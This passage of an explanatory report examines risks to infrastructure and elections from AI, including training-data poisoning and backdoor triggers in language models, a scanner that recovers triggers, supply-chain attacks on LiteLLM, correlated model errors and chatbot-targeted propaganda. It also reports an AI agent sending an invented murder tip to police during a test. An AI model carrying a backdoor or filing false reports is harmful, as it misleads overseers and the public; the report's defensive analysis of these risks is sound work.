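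The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest learned from over 20 times as much text. Those documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. Bigger models therefore may not be harder to poison, although many researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. An attacker still has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and it isn't clear whether the result holds for much larger models.

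Gibberish would disrupt a control-room assistant, but staff would notice it. Plausible but false advice would be more dangerous, though a backdoor that produces it may be harder to train. The researchers came closer to such a backdoor by poisoning the further training of existing models, which then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In these experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

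Matsuoka points out that a backdoor's trigger could be as ordinary as a date, the name of a tool or two common technical terms in the same message. A vocabulary of 10,000 terms can be paired in almost 50 million ways, so a tester who tries inputs one by one is unlikely to find the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a better way to search for the triggers that activate backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the team's scanner gets a model to reproduce some of that text, looks for possible triggers in it and checks whether they change the model's behaviour in ways characteristic of a backdoor. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of deliberately poisoned models. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't run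 it.

An attacker can poison the data a model looks up without influencing its training, as propagandists do when they publish articles for chatbots to find. Matsuoka counts false records in an agent's memory or document store as implants but not as weight backdoors, because they don't change the model and an operator can remove them by cleaning the store.

The field evidence is much stronger for malware than for weight backdoors. Besides the two LiteLLM attacks, a campaign in May 2026 put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including one that connects programs to Mistral AI's models. For now, criminals who can steal a publishing token have little need for a weight backdoor. The evidence for weight backdoors comes mainly from models that researchers poisoned themselves. In a review of evidence up to August 5, 2026, Matsuoka found no public case of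 a hidden implant that spread to many agents, lay dormant and then set off destructive actions. That is only weak reassurance about weight backdoors, because one that has never been triggered may show no signs.

### What signatures, pinned versions and inventories catch

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since. Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component so that new releases don't install automatically. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, packages and other parts of an AI system, with their versions and origins.

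| Check | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Poisoned tool description | Backdoor from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Could have caught it | Missed it | Misses it if the malicious server's owner signs | Misses it if the developer signs the finished model |
| Pin to an older version | Blocked it | Blocked it | Misses it if the server can change its text | Misses it if the pinned model has the backdoor |
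| Bill of materials | Helps find affected machines | Helps find affected machines | Helps only if it lists the server | May identify the dataset, but not the bad documents |

In March the attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. If LiteLLM had already been signing its packages and had kept the signing key out of the environment that Trivy could read, users could have noticed the missing signature. The October malware had a genuine signature. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which leaves no long-lived key to steal. Keyless signing probably wouldn't have stopped the October attacker, who used the real release system. A provenance record, which identifies the source code a release came from, might have revealed the switch to the malicious copy, but only to someone who compared it with the expected source.

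Pinning worked better, provided the pin was fixed. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) was safe in March because it pinned its dependencies. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in October the official images were malicious, and that labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them until 14:20 UTC. Version labels can also be reassigned to different code, as happened with Trivy's add-on. Pinning to a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, is safer because any change to the file produces a different hash.

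LiteLLM also planned to wait before adopting new versions of the software it depends on. A one-day delay would have protected operators from all three malicious LiteLLM releases, which were available for only hours. But it would also delay urgent security fixes by a day unless staff made exceptions. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the problem first, which happened in March because of a bug in the malware.

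A bill of materials is most useful after an attack is discovered. A utility that has never heard of LiteLLM can search its inventory and find that an agent framework installed it. The inventory wouldn't have revealed the attack beforehand, because the malicious packages had the right name and a normal version number. It might also have omitted Trivy, which ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline but wasn't part of the product customers received.

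## How does one failure spread through logistics and shared services?

A failure can spread because one company needs another's goods, or because many companies depend on the same supplier, as LiteLLM's users did. Freight is exposed in both ways because it relies on low inventories and shared software. The most costly documented cases so far were attacks on conventional software or accidents involving it, and none targeted AI. They show how much harm a stoppage can do, but not how likely an attack on a freight company's AI is to succeed.

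### Where AI makes decisions in freight

Getting goods to a shop or hospital takes a series of decisions, many of which software now makes or proposes. Amazon, for example, said in July 2025 that it had a million warehouse robots and was introducing an AI model called DeepFleet to coordinate their movements.

| Decision | What the software works from | What a false input could cause |
|---|---|---|
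| How much to order | Past sales, stock counts, planned promotions | Empty shelves, or a surplus that nobody buys |
| Which route a truck takes | Traffic, road closures, delivery times | Late deliveries |
| Where a warehouse robot goes | Records of where each item is | Goods that are in the building but that nobody can find |
| Where a port stacks a container | Expected arrival times of ships and trucks | Cranes digging out buried containers while ships wait |

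Many of these inputs come from other companies, so an attacker may be able to falsify one without breaking into the system that uses it.

Suppose a warehouse sells 1,000 cases of baby formula a day, receives each order three days after placing it and keeps one day's sales in reserve. Someone corrupts the sales data, and the forecast, which sets the daily order, drops to 800 cases. For three days nothing looks wrong, because earlier orders are still arriving. From the fourth day, the warehouse sells 200 cases more than it receives:

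*days until empty = reserve ÷ (daily sales − daily deliveries) = 1,000 ÷ 200 = 5*

The reserve runs out at the end of the eighth day, and after that one customer in five goes without. Deliveries take three days, so a planner has to correct the order by the morning of the sixth day, when the warehouse still holds 600 cases. With ten days' sales in reserve, the same error would take 50 days to empty the warehouse, and somebody would almost certainly notice before then.

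Most ordering software also tracks stock and would order more as the shelves emptied, so an attacker would probably have to falsify the stock count too. This already happens by accident, and retailers call it *phantom inventory*. The records show goods that aren't there, so the software doesn't reorder them.

If only this warehouse has the false forecast, nine similar warehouses nearby could lend it their reserves of 9,000 cases, which would cover its shortfall for another 45 days. If all ten buy their forecasts from the same supplier, they all run out on the same evening and have nothing to lend each other.

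### Three attacks on conventional systems

In June 2017, malware spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments attribute the attack to Russia's military. The malware reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and put its losses at $250 to $300 million. Staff went back to working by hand, and according to Maersk's chairman the volume of freight fell by only about 20%.

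The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) did much of its damage to other companies. JLR stopped production on September 1 and didn't restart for five weeks, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations. The cost is a modeled estimate, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and excludes any ransom. ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack was* adds that the cost could rise if the attack had seriously affected operational technology.

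The attackers targeted only JLR, according to *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), a newsletter item from the NFDA, the British car dealers' association. The harm spread because car factories keep few parts in stock and their suppliers deliver shortly before the parts go into a car. When JLR stopped buying, its suppliers still had workers and finished parts but ran short of orders. The usual worry about this arrangement is that the factory will run short of parts.

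JLR bears over half the cost of the attack, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The other affected organisations therefore lost less than £950 million together, or under £190,000 each on average. Their losses probably varied widely, from dealers who sold a few cars late to parts makers with no other large customer.

Later in September, an attack on a single product disrupted several airports. The American company Collins Aerospace makes MUSE, a system that lets airlines share check-in desks and kiosks. On September 19, ransomware, which attackers use to lock a victim's files and demand payment, took it offline. London Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were among the worst-hit airports, according to DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025), and staff had to process passengers by hand. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that five days later Collins was still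 restoring the software and Berlin's airport was warning of more cancellations.

The affected copies of MUSE ran on customers' networks, not those of RTX, Collins's parent company, according to a regulatory filing described by CyberInsider. Running a supplier's software on your own network therefore doesn't guarantee protection from the supplier's failures. An AI scheduling product that several ports install on their own machines could have the same weakness.

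These attackers caused disruption by stopping ordinary computers, so none of them had to fool a model. An attack that corrupted a planning model without stopping it might cost less per day but last longer, because a bad forecast is much harder to notice than an outage.

### Ships that lose their position

The freight industry already has experience with false and missing inputs from satellite navigation. Ships face spoofing, which imitates the satellite signal, and jamming, which drowns it out with noise. A ship's receiver supplies the position shown on the ship's charts and broadcast to other ships and ports. Port software that predicts arrivals from those broadcasts may then use wrong positions, even though whoever is jamming the signal is not targeting the port's AI.

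Much of the interference is around the Strait of Hormuz, where war between Iran and the United States began on February 28, 2026. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data and anti-jamming services, counted about 6,700 affected vessels worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, with 57% of the events already in the Gulf. Its *Q1 2026 Risk Report* (Gidron, 2026) gives nearly a million jamming incidents and more than 1,100 affected vessels for the first quarter of 2026. The 1,100 probably covers only the Gulf in the war's first two weeks, the period Windward ties it to elsewhere. As a total for the quarter, it would mean the number of affected ships fell sharply as the war began, which is implausible. The million incidents can't be a count of ships, and one ship may account for hundreds of them.

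Official reports describe the trend in interference but don't give counts. In August, the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that collects merchant ships' reports, put interference below its March peak and described physical attacks as a greater concern. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre, reported that interference in the Gulf had increased again by November 12. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that jamming was targeting up to 1,000 ships a day near the strait. Far fewer ships were passing through the strait each day, so the figure probably includes ships at anchor or elsewhere in the region.

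Some work can't continue without a reliable position. Jamming sometimes left the Dutch company Fugro's survey ships unable to work at all, its chief executive told Reuters, according to MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026). Fugro said disruption from the war had cut its 2026 earnings by €25 million, though restrictions on where ships could go also contributed. The company is fitting antennas and software that filter out the jamming. Other shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation, which works only while ships have crews who can take over.

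### A hundred operators and one model

A strong jammer can disrupt ships from many companies at once, because they rely on the same satellites. A shared AI model creates the same risk of common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes many systems fail together.

Suppose 100 water utilities each have a 1% chance per year of losing their AI to an attack. If these failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more happen in the same year is:

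*P(20 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 20 to 100 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰*

Here *C(100, k)* is the number of ways to pick *k* utilities out of 100. By this formula, 20 or more utilities fail in about one year in 40 billion billion. If all 100 utilities instead depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing each year, 20 or more fail in about one year in 100. The expected number of utility failures is one per year in both cases.

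Using several models changes the result in a less obvious way:

| Arrangement | At least one utility fails | 20 or more fail | All 100 fail | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 63% | 2.5 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| Five independent models, 20 utilities each | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| One shared model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |

With five models instead of one, losing at least 20 utilities is almost five times as likely, while losing all 100 becomes extremely unlikely. Five models are therefore much safer if the remaining utilities and the emergency services can cover 20 failures, but they make a disaster more likely if losing 20 is already a disaster.

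The tiny probability in the first row offers little reassurance, because real systems are almost never fully independent. Suppose each utility still has a 1% chance of failing per year, but a tenth of that risk comes from a shared software library, which has a 0.1% chance per year of taking down all 100. The chance of 20 or more failures is then about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the library. A regulator who measured each utility's risk separately would still find 1%, the same as if the utilities were independent.

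### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models fail on different inputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of this problem, called *algorithmic monoculture*, to Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization yet leave everyone worse off than separate, less consistent judgments would.

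Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. In one dataset, 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

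Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If a utility uses two good models to check each other, the second may therefore approve the first one's error. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake.

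These rates probably overstate what the models have in common. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and an error in the answer key would make several good models appear wrong on the same question. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measurement of excess agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one includes.

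Forecasting is closer to what freight companies use AI for. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes had become known. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so a high correlation doesn't prove the models share a flaw. The cause may not matter much to a company choosing a backup model, since the backup's forecast fails along with the first either way.

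Neither experiment involved an attacker. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different attacks it takes to defeat a chosen share of a group of models. The score is the smallest number of attacks needed, divided by the size of the group. For defeating all eight models in a group, the score is 1/8 if one attack is enough and 1 if each model needs its own. Finding the true minimum is impractical, so the researchers searched for one input that defeated as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest.

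They then tested the effect of *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Defeating all eight language models in a group from five developers took an average of 5.4 attacks. The average fell to 4.1 after the team trained all eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied group of six models, the same training reduced the average from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

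In a third group, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the group score by 15% but the models' average individual robustness by only 5%. A buyer who tested each model alone would have missed most of the change. Products with different brand names may also have been trained on the same model's outputs without the buyer knowing.

The attacker in the experiment had full access to the models' weights and was trying to get harmful answers from chatbots, not to misdirect agents that run equipment, so the exact numbers don't apply to a port or a utility. But the general result matches those of the prompt-injection competitions, where attacks that beat one company's model often worked on another's.

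### When a shared service breaks by accident

The widest recent failures of shared services were accidents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file for a program that runs at the core of Windows. The file made the program try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. Many couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

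The 8.5 million machines that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed were less than 1% of all Windows computers. The harm was so large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to how much infrastructure depends on it.

On October 20, 2025, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, interfered with each other. One was slow and wrote an outdated set of internet addresses for a database service. The other then deleted that set as obsolete, which left the service with no address. Amazon restored the database within three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on it took about 15 hours to recover fully. Some Amazon warehouse workers reported waiting in break rooms because their systems were down. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft's cloud service caused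 an outage of about eight hours that affected customers including Alaska Airlines.

The failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, came closest to an AI failure. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to classify visitors as people or bots, and regularly sends its machines a file listing the characteristics the model should consider. On November 18, 2025, a database change filled this file with duplicates, pushing it over a fixed size limit, and the software that loaded it crashed around the world. ChatGPT and X, among other services, became hard to reach. The model had not misclassified anyone, and there was no attack, although Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected one.

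The CrowdStrike and Amazon accidents show how far a fault in a shared service can spread, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan did on a smaller scale. They don't show that an outsider could cause such a fault, because the companies' staff, or programs acting with their authority, already had the access that an attacker would first have to steal.

### When one large supplier is safer

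A large supplier can afford better security staff than a small water utility and can fix a flaw for all its customers in one afternoon. If 100 utilities each maintained their own system, some would take months to install the same fix. Their failures might not be independent either, since 100 badly maintained copies of the same software share its flaws. In that case, one well-run service reduces both the number of failures and the chance that many happen together.

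How much safer the shared supplier has to be depends on how quickly the harm grows. If ten failures at once are exactly ten times as bad as one, the supplier only has to beat the utilities' own 1% risk. But ten simultaneous failures may be far worse than that, because the utilities can't lend each other crews or spare parts. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten at once are 100 times as bad as one:

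*expected harm, 100 independent systems = variance + mean² = 0.99 + 1² = 1.99*

*expected harm, one shared model = 100² × r = 10,000r*

Here *r* is the chance that the shared model fails in a year, and the unit is the harm from a single failure. The shared model does less harm than the separate systems only if *r* is below about 0.02%, which would make it 50 times as safe as them. An excellent supplier might achieve that, but it would be very hard for an operator to verify, because a supplier that fails once in 5,000 years and one that fails once in 100 could both go a decade without a failure.

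Quick repair strengthens the supplier's case when operators can manage without the service in the meantime. A port that can plan by hand for two days can tolerate a 15-hour outage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but this helped much less because it didn't restart the machines that had crashed. An update channel that reaches every customer quickly can spread faults as well as fixes, and CrowdStrike has since begun sending files of this kind to a small group first.

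*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends shared algorithms more broadly. It argues that comparing them to a single crop, which one disease can wipe out, isn't enough to show that monoculture in decisions is bad, and that the other common objections fail or aren't decisive. But its main examples are hiring and lending, and the objections it considers concern matters such as whether everyone rejects the same applicant. The crop comparison fits infrastructure much better, because an attacker acts like the disease and neighbours depend on each other's surplus.

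### Following a failure through a power grid

Shared software is only one of the ways a failure can travel. The survey by Thapa and colleagues, published in August 2026, divides the risk from advanced AI in infrastructure into five dimensions. They illustrate these with the electricity-grid scenario in which a tired employee accepts unsafe advice from a manipulated AI assistant. Beyond that first mistake, the scenario continues into neighbouring systems:

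| Dimension | What it covers | In the grid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do | The attacker uses AI to prepare the manipulation |
| Infiltration pathways | How an attacker gets in through data, models or suppliers | A manual, supplier notice or model update contains false information |
| Cross-system propagation | How a failure spreads to other systems | Other tools reuse the false information, and neighbouring equipment comes under strain |
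| Control authority | Who is really in control | The employee approves advice that looks routine |
| Response capacity | Whether the organization can detect the problem and recover | The operator and the supplier are unsure who should act, which delays the repair |

The switching action in this scenario could overload other parts of the grid without breaking anything, by changing the settings of protective equipment or the assumptions staff use to decide which power stations should run. Meanwhile, automated tools copy the false information into their own records, so correcting the original document no longer corrects everything that relied on it. An investigator who looked only for a hacked component might find none.

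Thapa and colleagues also warn that protective AI can make a disturbance worse. Two such systems might respond to each other's corrections and push the grid further from its normal state. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures had a different cause, but both began in products that customers used for protection.

Thapa and colleagues present the grid scenario as an illustration, not an actual incident. Of the 226 sources in their review, 157 concern what AI lets attackers and defenders do, and only 23 concern how failures spread between systems. They describe the evidence on this spread as comparatively sparse, partly because it is hard to observe. Researchers can't corrupt a working grid to see which connected systems fail, whereas they can test an attack on a single model on a laptop.

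## How are elections and public institutions exposed?

Many voters now ask chatbots about elections, and public offices use software to check signatures, identities and benefit claims. An attacker can plant misleading information where a chatbot will find it, or attack the software an office uses. Propagandists have planted such information and have also used AI to imitate public opinion, which is an attack with AI rather than on it. There is little evidence that either method changed votes. Criminals have fooled automated identity checks to steal public money, but there appears to be no public record of an attack on AI that election officials use.

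### Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for the ratings company NewsGuard, reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they are meant for web crawlers, the programs that collect text for search engines and AI models. The articles could mislead a chatbot that finds them in a web search, or poison the training data of a future model.

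NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, all ten repeated at least some of the false material and seven cited Pravda articles. A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5%.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
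|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each presented in three ways | 13 prompts, each used eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the prompts. NewsGuard normally presents each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Its 33% figure therefore doesn't measure the risk to someone who asks an honest question. Alyukov and colleagues took five prompts from NewsGuard, wrote five about obscure details in Pravda stories, and used three about well-known claims that news outlets had debunked. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

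The study's own 416 answers provide less evidence than their number suggests, because three of the four chatbots rarely changed their verdict when asked the same question again. The study also left out six of the chatbots that NewsGuard had tested, and the companies had had several weeks to react to the widely reported audit. Both tests used models that are now old, so neither percentage applies to today's chatbots.

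In the academic study, Pravda sites appeared in 20 of the 160 answers about obscure details and 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts, but in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims. Only four of these 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, though about ten others presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues mainly blame *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little.

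A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because someone who invents an event is the only source on it. Riddle, an outlet that covers Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, since propaganda works best where there is little else to read. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target such gaps but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

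### Planted news in a local race

Individual congressional races can leave a similar gap, and someone tried to fill it before the American midterm elections of November 2026. When the broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, the chatbot listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, which looks like a local newspaper. All 16 of the site's stories were about McCann, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race.

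ChatGPT cited the network of fake local news sites in 19 test answers, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. The deception lay in posing as reporters, so the operators didn't need to break into anything or publish a false statement. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which suggests that AI companies can filter out at least some of this material. Nobody has measured how many voters saw such answers or changed their minds because of them.

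Planted articles matter more if chatbots also suggest whom to vote for. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes another NPR test, in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. When NPR said the user was in a hurry, four of the five listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in a sample from September.

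### How often chatbots are wrong without an attacker

Chatbots also give voters wrong information when nobody is trying to mislead them. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using questions that people often type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

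A third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have given wrong or outdated answers about 7% of the time on average. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

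Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its programming interface. IFPG said the interface and the public website had given similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", apparently referring to NPR's test of voting advice and not to these questions. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a separate review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, which found error rates as high as 48%.

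Accidental errors this common could hide a deliberate attack. If planted pages raised the share of misleading answers from 6% to 7%, a monitor would need about 9,500 answers from before the attack and 9,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. An attack aimed at one county would barely change the national average, though local officials could find it by asking the AI system about their own deadlines.

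### Software inside election offices

Much of the software that decides who can vote is simpler than a chatbot. To find people who have registered twice, officials compare names and birth dates across lists, but different people often share both. Among 1,000 voters with the same name whose birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, chance alone should produce about 23 matching pairs:

*(1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) ÷ (60 × 365) ≈ 23*

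*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) examines Crosscheck, a programme that compared voter lists between American states. It estimates that one of Crosscheck's proposed rules for removing duplicates would have deleted about 300 registrations used for apparently legitimate votes for every one used to vote twice. An attacker could exploit such a rule without fooling a model, by adding false records to one state's list so that genuine voters on another look like duplicates.

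Some counties use image-recognition software to compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with one on file. In 2020, Clark County in Nevada used a machine to approve about 30% of signatures, and staff checked the rest. In a 2019 study of signature-checking models, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira found it easy to alter a scanned image so that a model rejected a genuine signature, but harder to get a forgery accepted. Clark County's process limits the effect of the easier attack because staff check the signatures that the machine rejects. The study used digitally altered images, so a real attacker would also need access to the county's scans.

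Researchers have also attacked models that read the marks on ballots. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood and colleagues trained neural networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble, then printed and scanned altered ballots that the networks misread. They point out that an attack with a 5% success rate could change the result of a close race. The study tested a possible design rather than machines in use, and an attacker would have to get the altered ballots into an election.

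### Fooling the benefits office

Criminals have deceived AI in other parts of government. In 2020 and 2021, a man in New Jersey used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits from California, according to the US Justice Department. An automated service compared each applicant's selfie with the photo on a driving licence. The man wore wigs and submitted fake licences with matching photos of himself, so the software correctly matched the faces.

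Chinese prosecutors described a more technical attack in 2021. Two people in Shanghai had bought photos of strangers, animated them to blink and nod, and fed the videos to the tax authority's face-recognition system in place of a phone's camera feed. They used the accounts they gained this way to issue fake tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan (76 million dollars). The purpose in both cases was fraud, but someone who wanted to disrupt a benefits system could use the same methods to file claims in other people's names.

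An office that trusts its software too much can do great harm even without an attacker. Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse claimants of fraud, and a later state review found that 93% of 22,427 fully automated accusations were wrong. If an attacker had altered that system's data, the extra false accusations would have been hard to tell from the ones it was already producing.

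### Tips and comments from nobody

Public offices also have to accept messages from strangers. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during a test. *Fortune* reported in October that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody had attacked the model or the police, but the incident shows that an AI agent can get a false report into a public intake channel without anyone intending it to. The handling of one tip is little evidence of whether the police could cope with thousands of varied and plausible ones.

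In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in a public consultation on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with simple software. The comments included many duplicates and stock phrases, which made the fakes easier to spot.

People can use language models to flood public consultations with fake comments that are hard to detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and people who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and asked it to remove them. Officials are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes,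 so sending the same argument a thousand times has limited benefit. But they still have to read the comments, and fake ones can bury the real ones.

### A forecast about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) predict a larger version of this on social media. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms.

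People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Ten friends independently recommending a candidate is more informative than one person recommending the candidate ten times. A swarm could make one operator look like many unconnected people in different communities, giving readers a false impression of broad agreement. Older networks of fake accounts also tried this, but they tended to post the same text at the same times, which made them easier to detect.

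The historical evidence in the paper is less alarming. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the campaign depended on human labour, which made it expensive and slow to adapt, and that AI removes those limits. That is plausible, but more posts won't necessarily reach the other 99% of users or persuade them. The paper presents its warnings as conditional forecasts and notes that growing scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets could weaken the effect.

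### What OpenAI caught

Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 look more like traditional propaganda. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, but also for some fake leaked documents.

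OpenAI rates influence campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. A campaign rated 1 stays within one community or platform, while one rated 6 provokes a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). None of the five campaigns in that article scored above 2. The Russian campaign scored 5, the highest rating OpenAI had given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

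The operation earned that score with a trick that hardly needed AI. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that coverage in Poland then led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they hadn't caused.

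The Iranian campaign depended more on AI. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitched them to editors under seven false names. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of them. OpenAI rated the articles at 4 and the campaign's AI-written social media comments, which drew little attention, at 2. OpenAI sees the same pattern across 30 campaigns, with stories placed in real media spreading further than posts from fake accounts.

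These ratings measure how far a campaign spread, not whether it persuaded anyone. An elaborate Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August reached relatively small audiences, according to its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). None of these campaigns resembled the autonomous swarms described in the *Science* paper. But OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so its reports can't rule out a swarm running on freely downloadable models.

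### Why a failed attack can still do damage

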